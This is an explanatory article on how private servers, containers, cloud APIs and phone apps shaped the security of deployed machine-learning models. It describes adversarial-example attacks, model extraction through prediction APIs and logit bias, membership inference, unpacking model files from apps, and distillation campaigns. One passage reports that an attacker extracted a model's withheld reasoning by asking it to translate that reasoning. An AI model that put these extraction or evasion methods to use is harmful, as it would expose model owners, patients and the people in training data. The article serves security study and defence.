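# How Cloud, Mobile and Containerised Architectures Changed the Security of Deployed Machine Learning

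## A deployed model on a private server

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers fitted to examples, rather than on rules that somebody wrote. Training fits the weights, and inference is running the trained model on a new input to get an output. A deployment is the trained model together with the software, hardware and accounts through which people use it, and a weakness in any of these can expose the rest.

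Until about 2010, an organisation that used a model usually ran it on its own computer. Since then, developers have moved models behind public cloud interfaces, into phone apps, into containers (a way of packaging programs) and onto rented graphics processors that several customers share. Each move changed who could copy a model, alter it, read its users' data or run up its operator's bill. The older arrangement is still in use. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on language models sold as services, reports that deployment in an environment the customer controls or audits is common in finance, healthcare and government.

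### A hospital's skin-lesion classifier

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the probability of melanoma from a close-up photograph of a mole. The model runs on one server in the hospital's machine room. Dermatologists log in from workstations on the internal network, upload a photograph and get the probability back. The hospital's firewall blocks every outside connection to the server.

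The hospital is invented but the model is ordinary. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built one from ResNet-50, a public image-recognition network that comes already trained on everyday photographs. They continued its training on images of benign and malignant lesions from a public archive, and on test images the result was right 87.6% of the time. Suppose the hospital did the same and added photographs of its own patients. Its deployment then contains six things that an attacker might want to steal, spoil or use up:

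- the weights, a file of roughly 100 megabytes, which together with the network's structure lets anyone run the classifier anywhere;
- the training data, including the patients' photographs and diagnoses;
- the inputs and outputs of daily use, which are medical records too;
- the serving code, meaning the program that receives a photograph, resizes it, runs the model and returns the answer, with all the libraries it needs;
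- credentials, such as the password with which the server opens the patient database;
- computing time.

Zhou and colleagues' similar list for language models also includes behaviour, the policies that a model should follow when it answers. Behaviour matters much more for a chatbot than for a program that returns one number. The table shows who can reach what in the hospital when everything works as intended.

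| Asset | Dermatologist with a login | Server administrator | Outsider on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only through the model's answers | Can read, copy and replace them | No access, though the public starting weights are a download away |
| Training data | None directly | Can read and change all of it | Only the public archive |
| Inputs and outputs | Own patients' | Everyone's | No access |
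| Serving code | None | Can read and change it | Only its open-source parts |
| Credentials | Own password | Every key stored on the machine | No access |
| Computing time | By uploading photographs | Without limit | No access |

The right-hand column is the strength of the arrangement, and the middle column is its weakness.

A trust boundary is a line between parties or components that should not have to trust each other. Zhou and colleagues find five in a language model service: between the caller and the interface, between customers whose requests share a machine, between instructions and outside material in the text the model processes, between the customer and the provider, and between the provider and its upstream suppliers. The hospital has no fellow customers and no provider, and its classifier takes no written instructions, so only the boundaries at the login page and in the supply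 chain remain. The hospital downloaded ResNet-50's original weights, and most of the libraries in its serving code, from people it has never met, a dependence that is easy to overlook in a building with a good firewall.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and cost

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read an asset. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies both theft of the weights and leaks of training data as "privacy" problems, as machine learning researchers tend to. "Confidentiality", the older term from computer security, covers both without implying that the weights are personal information.

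Integrity means that nobody changes an asset or distorts its results without authority. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models stored on phones, defines integrity for a model file as protection against malicious modification or replacement. An attacker can also leave the file untouched and submit a photograph doctored to produce the wrong answer. NIST counts this as an integrity violation too, because the system then fails at the task its owner set for it. A checksum on the weights file can detect a swapped model but not a doctored photograph.

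Availability means that authorised users get answers reliably and on time. Bounded cost means that there is a limit on what hostile or careless use can make the owner pay. On a private server, the fixed capacity that limits cost also makes the machine easy to overwhelm. The hospital has already bought its machine, so a flood of requests adds hardly any expense but creates a queue in the dermatology clinic. Researchers have given availability and cost little attention. Among the 120 studies of language model services that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concerned the model's behaviour, while a combined 13.3% concerned availability and cost, accountability, and whether customers get the service they pay for.

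### What programs on one machine share

A hospital server rarely runs only one program. Suppose an intruder has broken into the appointment-booking system, which runs on the same machine as the classifier. How hard it is for the intruder to reach the classifier's weights depends on whether the hospital runs the two programs as processes (plain running programs), containers or virtual machines.

| Layer, from top to bottom | Two processes | Two containers | Two virtual machines |
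|---|---|---|---|
| Program and its working memory | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Files and libraries | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Operating system kernel | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Physical machine | Shared | Shared | Shared |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and gives programs access to memory, disk and the network. It keeps the memory of two processes separate, but both use the same disk, and only file permissions stop the booking system from opening the model's weights file. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in isolation on the shared kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among several virtual machines.

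Containers existed before the company Docker released its engine in 2013, but that release made them popular, largely because they are light. Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* lists typical sizes of tens of megabytes for a packaged container and tens of gigabytes for a virtual machine. The same page advertises the strongest default isolation in the industry. The *Multi-tenancy* page of Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, because they are processes on a shared kernel and mount some of the host's file systems. The two descriptions are compatible. Moving the booking system from a bare process into a container hides the weights file from it, but a flaw in the kernel can still let an intruder out.

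A container starts from a container image, a package of all the files the program needs. Developers build the image, test it and store it in a registry, from which other machines fetch it. If the hospital's developers put the weights inside the image, which is convenient, everyone who can download the image has the weights. An orchestrator, such as Kubernetes, fetches the image and starts the containers. According to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a person specifies how many containers should run a given image and with what resources, and the orchestrator chooses the machines and may restart the containers elsewhere if a machine fails.

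Programs in such a cluster often identify themselves to one another using service accounts, which are software identities with their own permissions. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* page, Kubernetes gives every running workload a service account's credentials unless someone turns this off. Since version 1.22, these credentials expire and rotate automatically; earlier versions issued permanent ones. The default account has almost no permissions, but if an administrator has allowed the classifier's account to read stored passwords, an intruder who takes over the classifier can read them too.

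A tenant is one of several customers who share a provider's machines or services. Kubernetes' documentation also uses the word for teams inside one organisation, so two hospital departments sharing a cluster would count as tenants.

These partitions separate programs from one another, but none of them protects a program from the person who runs the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide that protection. *Trusted execution environments*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a TEE as a secure area in the central processor that runs code and handles data in isolation from the rest of the system. Because the hospital owns its server, a TEE would mainly protect against the hospital's own administrators.

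### With the weights and without them

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and architecture, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data, and uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

Having the weights makes an attack on the model's answers a matter of calculation. During training, software computes a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the model with weights $\theta$ gives a bad answer for an image $x$ with true label $y$. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would make the loss grow fastest, and nudges the weights the opposite way to make the loss smaller. An attacker who has the weights can run the same calculation with the roles exchanged, leaving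 $\theta$ alone and nudging the pixels to make the loss larger. Projected gradient descent, the method that Finlayson and colleagues used, repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, and $\Pi$ returns any value that has moved too far from the original to within the allowed limit. Finlayson and colleagues took 20 steps and allowed no value to change by more than 0.02.

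Such faint changes can matter because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose the classifier's score were a weighted sum of those values, and that the score was the logarithm of the odds of melanoma. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each has a weight of size 0.001, then moving every value by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 3. That is enough to lower the probability of melanoma from 95% to just under 50%. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and shift the score by only about 0.01. Real networks are not plain sums, but Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers generally attribute this vulnerability to the parts of them that behave like one.

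The attack reduced their skin-lesion model's accuracy from 87.6% to zero, and the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. For the black-box test, they calculated the changes on a second network, which they had trained independently with the same architecture, and then submitted the altered images to the first. Accuracy fell to 37.9%. Keeping the weights secret therefore helped the skin-lesion model, but in a parallel test on photographs of the retina, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.01%, hardly better than when the weights were exposed. The attacker in these tests knew the architecture, which is realistic in medicine, where developers reuse a handful of public networks and name them in their publications. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), which mostly simulates white-box attacks on skin-lesion models, also notes that open-source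 architectures make black-box attacks easier.

Black-box attackers can also work from the model's answers alone, by changing an image slightly, checking the result and trying again. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With enough queries, an attacker can also build a working copy of the model. The hospital requires a login for each query, and a thousand near-identical photographs of one mole should stand out to anyone who reads the logs.

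Newer classifiers have the same weakness. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, used a single gradient step to cut a melanoma model's accuracy from 84.8% to 8.5% on a test set that was half melanomas, where guessing would score about 50%. Results vary with the data and the size of the permitted change. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), projected gradient descent left a ResNet-50 for skin diseases at 70.0% accuracy and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, at 27.6%. Adversarial training, which adds doctored images with their correct labels to the training set, brought the transformer back to 90.0% on such images. However, the study tried only this one attack, and NIST warns that stronger attacks have often broken published defences. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, which in a cancer clinic means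 missed melanomas or needless surgery.

### Old software and people with keys

A model on a private server can also be insecure, because the software around it may go unpatched for years. Finlayson and colleagues describe hospital software as monolithic, proprietary and expensive to change, and expect vulnerabilities in it to persist for years. Their example is the International Classification of Diseases, the code book that hospitals use for diagnoses. In 2013 most hospitals were still using the ninth edition, from 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990, and estimates for the switch ran to $20 million and 15 years for a major centre. A security patch is usually a much smaller change, but an institution that takes decades to update its code book is unlikely to install patches promptly.

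Containers made patching easier. Developers build a new image with the fix in it rather than repairing a running container, and the orchestrator replaces the old containers. Chandramouli and colleagues write that this may let organisations move from quarterly releases to weekly or daily ones. They add that responsibility for patching then passes largely from the operations team to the developers, which helps only if the developers know they have it.

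The firewall does not stop attacks by authorised users. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier confirms the need. American dermatologists commonly earn a fee per procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. A dishonest doctor with a valid login could get removals approved by adding a faint calculated pattern to borderline photographs, which a human reviewer would have trouble noticing. As one countermeasure, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the camera store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each photograph as it takes it, so that an auditor can later detect tampering. The hash would not reveal a patterned sticker on the lens, because the sticker alters the picture before the camera records it.

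An administrator with full rights on the server can copy the weights to a memory stick, read every patient's photographs, or replace the model with one that misses melanomas. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt the files to use them. The hospital can split the administrator's powers among several people and send the logs to a machine that none of them controls, but small hospitals may not have enough staff to do this.

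## Cloud prediction APIs, from the 2010s

The hospital could also stop running its own server and rent a model from a cloud company. By 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, all sold machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a table of examples and the company trained a model on it. The customer then sent new cases to a prediction API, a network interface that takes an input and returns the model's output but not the model itself. Amazon and Google did not let anyone download the finished model, including the customer who had supplied the data. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for queries, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per thousand.

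Selling a model's answers one at a time makes sense only if buyers cannot reconstruct the model from them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observed that these businesses all assumed the model would stay secret, and showed that the assumption failed for every service they examined. Their attacks are a form of model extraction, which means recovering a model, or a working copy of it, from its answers, files or memory. They trained models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's, then copied them through the public interface. Each copy in the table agreed with its original on every input they tested.

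| Service | What the model predicted | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Which digit a handwritten image shows | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | How a person likes steak cooked | 4,013 | 2,088 |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the first two copies cost 7 cents and 15 cents.

### Solving for the weights

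The attack was cheap because the services returned a precise probability along with each label. Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Its models used logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Rearranging the formula undoes the squeezing:

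$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can calculate the left-hand side from the API's answer. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $b$, and $d+1$ suitable queries determine them all.

Suppose a model has two inputs. The attacker submits (0,0) and gets 0.5. Since log(0.5/0.5) is 0 and both inputs are 0, $b$ must be 0. The query (1,0) returns 0.731, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1, so the first weight is 1. The query (0,1) returns 0.269, so the second weight is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate, without paying for another query, that (3,1) would get 0.881. The queries have to be independent of one another. If the attacker had submitted (2,0) instead of (0,1), they would have learned nothing about the second weight.

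The number of queries depends on the number of inputs and not on the amount of training data, so copying a model takes the same number of queries whether it was trained on a hundred records or millions. The attack took 41 queries on average across the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried. Models with more classes have more weights to find. The digit model has 64 inputs and 10 classes, which gives 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and copying it took 650 queries.

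Decision trees, which BigML sold, have no such formula. A tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with its own label and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the leaf. They changed one feature of the input at a time, noted where the confidence value changed, and used those points to reconstruct the tests.

For neural networks the equations have no direct solution, but an attacker can search for weights that reproduce the answers, much as in ordinary training. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries, or five per unknown, produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The hospital's ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so copying it at the same rate would take around 125 million photographs, and the search might still fail.

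A copy also gives the attacker white-box access, which allows more powerful attacks that need the model's weights. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it, using about 800,000 queries for all 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the 40 faces on their own computer.

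### Finding out who was in the training data

Some attacks on a prediction API harm the people whose records trained the model, without copying the model itself. In membership inference, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a clinic trained its model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a patient's record was included also learns that patient's diagnosis.

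Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. The size and pattern of the difference vary, so Shokri and colleagues learned it from imitations of the target:

1. They gathered or invented records similar to the target's training data.
2. They used the same cloud service to train several "shadow models" on these records, noting which records went into which model.
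3. They queried each shadow model with records it had trained on and records it had not, and labelled the outputs "in" or "out".
4. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. They queried the real model with the record in question and gave its answer to the classifier.

In the main test, the target model sorted 10,000 shoppers into 100 types by their purchases. Half the records given to the attacker were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's precision, meaning the share of records it labelled as members that really were, was 94% for the median type of shopper on a Google-trained model and 74% on an Amazon-trained one. The attack also worked without any real data. Shokri and colleagues invented records by starting from random values and keeping the changes that raised the target's confidence, which took an average of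 156 queries per record. Precision on the Google model then fell only slightly, to 90% over all types, but the attack missed nearly half the members. Against a model that predicted hospital patients' main procedure, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures.

Precision would be much lower in most real searches, where few of the candidates are members. With real shadow data, the attack on the Google shopping model caught 99% of members and wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If 100 people in a pool of 10,000 were members, the attack would flag nearly 800 people, of whom only about one in eight would be members. An attacker who already had other reasons to suspect that a particular person was a member would learn more.

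Some models leaked almost nothing. The attack's precision was 50.3% against a model that predicted income and 50.5% against the shopping model when it had two types of shopper instead of 100. A two-class model's output contains only one independent number for an attacker to examine, and neither model did much better on its training data than on new data. The 100-type Google model was right on 99.9% of its training records and 65.6% of new ones, a sign of overfitting, which means memorising examples instead of learning general patterns. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage, because one Amazon model had a similarly large gap, 94.1% against 46.8%, but leaked less.

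Shokri and colleagues also tried several defences on a shopping model that they had trained themselves.

| Change | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% |
| Return only the three likeliest classes | 66% | 92% |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 66% | 89% |
| Return only the likeliest label | 66% | 66% |
| Moderate regularisation | 72% | 77% |
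| Strong regularisation | 63% | 53% |

Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which discourages memorising. A moderate penalty helped both the model and the people in the data, which makes regularisation the most attractive of these measures. In the hospital model, however, a penalty strong enough to reduce the attack to near guessing also cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record during training, protects against this attack by construction, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. *ML-Leaks* (2018) showed that the attack could work with fewer assumptions and a single shadow model, which makes it cheaper when the attacker pays a cloud service for each shadow model.

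### Recovering one layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far too large for anyone to solve for all their weights, but their last layer has a structure that gives it away. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. It first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers $g$, and then multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$, the projection layer, to get the scores:

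$$z = W g$$

The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

A model with a vocabulary of five tokens might compute its five scores from two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a-b$ and $2a+b$. Whatever the text, the first two scores determine the other three, so every possible set of scores lies on a plane in five-dimensional space. Similarly, LLaMA's 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

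Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They collected the scores for many random prompts and counted how many of the answers were independent, meaning that no combination of the others could produce them. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model on which they could check the result, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the true length of the model's list. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then gives the projection layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. No query can resolve the mixing, because a mixed $W$ with a correspondingly unmixed $g$ produces identical scores.

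OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. However, it also had a setting called logit bias, with which a developer could raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large number $B$ to the scores of four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token $R$ that was already the likeliest. The returned values $y$ contain an awkward term that depends on all the other scores, but it is the same for every token in one answer and disappears on subtraction:

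$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Repeating this through the vocabulary recovers every score relative to $R$.

With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the projection layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The lists turned out to have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo they measured only the length of the list, and estimated that the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI asked them not to publish the length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and published their own estimate of about 4,096. (This is Matthew Finlayson, and not the Finlayson of the skin-lesion attacks.)

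Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate use for the stolen layer and saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, though the length of the list is a clue to the model's total size, which companies keep secret. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped developers from combining two other settings that would have revealed the probabilities of every token in a prompt.

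Even a short list of scores can reveal more than the answer does. One test in *What do your logits know?* (2026) limited the attacker to the 20 highest scores, which standard APIs can expose. The researchers could still predict many attributes that the query did not cover, with better-than-chance accuracy.

### Training an imitator through customer accounts

A company can build a rival product without the original model's weights by sending that model many prompts and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call this imitation or distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The result is a different model that behaves similarly, at least on the kinds of prompt it was trained on.

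Early tests suggested that outsiders gained little by training their own models on a proprietary model's output. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) further trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of material from ChatGPT, much of it conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving they did no better than before the extra training, and sometimes worse. One model answered a technical question with the same overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the content was entirely wrong.

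Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate roughly 6,000 questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia. A model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting from a larger open model helped more than adding imitation data.

AI companies have since reported copying on a much larger scale. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By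 September, it had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a news report on the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) also describes one distillation case involving its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos.

These reports are compatible with the disappointing results of 2023. If an exchange averages 500 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 8 billion tokens, more than 50 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. The accused companies also had much stronger models of their own to build on. Fortune (2026) reports that the February campaigns concentrated on complex reasoning, coding and tool use, which is closer to the narrow imitation that worked.

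How much the copying contributed is in dispute. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Their advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February report. Its details need some caution, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

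The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In June the Chinese newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal by Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common technique across the industry and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. Outsiders would need the account records to check whether the three companies were responsible.

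### What the defences cost honest users

Rounding is the mildest restriction. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop extraction, and that rounding to two or three places weakened the attack but left it far more effective than one that used only labels. In the two-input example, rounding to one decimal place would turn 0.731 into 0.7 and the weights into 0.85 and −0.85. The copy's probabilities would be wrong, but because both weights happen to shrink by the same factor, it would still put every input in the same class as the original model.

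Returning only labels is a stronger defence, but it makes the API less useful. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, attackers needed up to 100 times as many queries, though an average of 827 was still enough to make copies of simple two-class models that were over 99% faithful. The hospital's dermatologists would see the same label for a mole with a 55% chance of melanoma and one with a 99% chance, and they need to know the difference to decide whom to see first.

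Language model providers can remove logit bias, but developers use it to restrict a model's output to permitted words. Carlini and colleagues suggest allowing either logit bias or probabilities in a request, but not both. This would make their attack about ten times as expensive and inconvenience only developers who need both. Adding random noise to the scores can also stop the attack, but it makes the scores less useful for everyone.

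Rate limits do little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. The later Alibaba campaign was easier to tell from ordinary use because, at its peak, a little over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, though a start-up that has just launched a popular product would also fit that description.

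To catch an attack spread over many accounts, a provider has to compare different customers' queries, and Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling them creates a privacy risk. Some copying may be almost impossible to recognise from the prompts, because real users wrote them. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on the replies.

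Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that Anthropic tightened verification for education and research accounts, so students and academics face extra checks too. The checks fail when the attacker buys access through a reseller. The US agencies describe a grey market of these resellers, known as "transfer stations".

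Anthropic also withholds some of its models' output, usually showing customers only a summary of a model's step-by-step reasoning because the full text is valuable training material. This makes it harder for developers to find out why an answer is wrong. Attackers have sometimes obtained the full reasoning anyway. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a news report in Ukrainian, describes one who asked the model to act as a translator and render its preceding working memory in Japanese.

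The US agencies' most troubling recommendation is that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would unknowingly pay for worse answers. There is little evidence on how often such mistakes happen. In the research that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, defences were tested on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks were.

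### Weights that stay with the provider

Despite these leaks, a prediction API protects a model's weights much better than distributing them does. The 2016 attacks made exact copies only of small models, and the 2024 attack on much larger ones recovered a single layer. A distillation campaign needs millions of exchanges and produces a model with different weights. If a developer puts the model file inside a phone app, however, an attacker may only need to download the app and extract the file.

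Providers can also repair a service centrally. When OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues, the new limits applied without customers installing an update. If researchers found a new way to fool the hospital's melanoma classifier, its supplier could retrain the model and replace it for every clinic at once. The provider also has a record of queries and can close abusive accounts. Anthropic could count the exchanges it objects to because they passed through its servers, whereas a model's owner has no record of queries to a copied weights file.

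## Models inside phone apps, from 2017

Suppose the hospital now wants patients to check their own moles at home. Its phone app could send each photograph to a prediction API, or it could contain the classifier and run it on the phone. Apple made running models on the phone much easier in 2017, when it introduced Core ML, its software for doing this on its devices, in iOS 11. Google released TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, the same year.

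If the classifier is in the app, the patient's photograph does not have to leave the phone. The app works without a network connection, and the hospital spends less on servers because the phones do the computing. The classifier also answers quickly. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's text-message classifiers took 13 to 52 milliseconds to answer on a simulated iPhone.

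By 2020, models on phones were about as common as remote ones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that contained models and 1,341 that called a remote model from Google, Amazon or Baidu. The remote models mostly handled speech and language. Of the apps with their own models, 872 used them for liveness detection, which checks that a living person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Banks and lenders use this check to stop impostors, so putting the models inside apps gave criminals their own copies of some of the models they most want to fool.

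In return, the hospital gives up control of the model file. Each patient administers their own phone and can copy or replace the weights. The hospital also lacks the query records and central repairs that a cloud service would provide.

Running the classifier on the phone protects the privacy of the app's users, but it may weaken privacy for the patients whose photographs trained it. Anyone with the model file can run membership inference on it as often as they like, without paying a fee or having their queries logged.

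### Unpacking the app

An Android app comes as a compressed archive that free tools can unpack. The attacker then searches the files inside for the model. Many model files have a recognisable extension, such as .tflite for TensorFlow Lite, and others can be identified by their contents. A TensorFlow Lite file, for example, has the characters "TFL3" starting at its fifth byte. This is called static extraction because the app does not have to run. The same search can also find keys to the developer's cloud accounts.

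Sun and colleagues automated the search. Their program looked for machine learning libraries in each app, then for large files with suitable names or in suitable folders. To find out which models were encrypted, it measured each file's entropy, or how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$. If all 256 values are equally common, $H$ reaches its maximum of 8. Encrypted data looks random and comes very close to 8, while ordinary model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The program counted a model as encrypted if it scored at least 7.99 and was not merely compressed.

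Sun and colleagues found that 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, left their models unprotected. That figure mostly describes Chinese app stores, because only 178 of the apps came from Google Play, where about three quarters were unprotected. They suggest that Chinese developers were more aware of the danger or faced more of it.

Two later studies looked at more apps. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, started from 427,471 free apps on Google Play in September 2021. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, reused Sun and colleagues' program on apps dating from 2020 onwards, from several stores.

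| Study | Apps collected | Models examined | Models open to simple extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 6,522 | 65% |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 15,435 | 61%, plus 37% in custom formats |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 16,500 | 49%, or 34% after removing duplicates |

The rows cover different app stores and use different definitions of protection, so they don't show a trend. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection. By that definition, 98% of the models in Ren and colleagues' Google Play apps were unprotected, because only 2% were encrypted. Nayan and colleagues report that model extraction became more successful over the years they covered, although by then developers had plenty of warnings and tools for protecting their models.

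Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about the leaks and heard back from five. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect a model.

### Reading the model from memory

An app with an encrypted model has to decrypt the model before running it. With the right tools, the phone's owner can then read the decrypted copy from the phone's memory, which is called dynamic extraction.

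Sun and colleagues used Frida, a free tool that inserts extra code into a running app. Their code copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. By then the model had loaded, and few apps had wiped it. To recognise a model, they searched each block for words that describe a neural network's layers, such as "conv1" and "relu", or checked whether the block was exactly the same size as the encrypted file.

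The researchers tried to recover models from memory in 82 apps and got the machine learning feature to run in 29. Many of the others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62% (the paper says 66%). Because developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, these 18 extractions affected 347 apps. One lending app encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again, but it decrypted all of them in memory.

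Other researchers have had less success with the same method. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete ones. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for a watermarking tool in which the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models tested. Some of the copies lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to use the model, and some apps decrypted their models in unfamiliar ways. Encryption therefore slows down an attacker who wants to process many apps automatically, but it offers less protection against a rival prepared to spend weeks on one valuable app.

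### Making the app do the work

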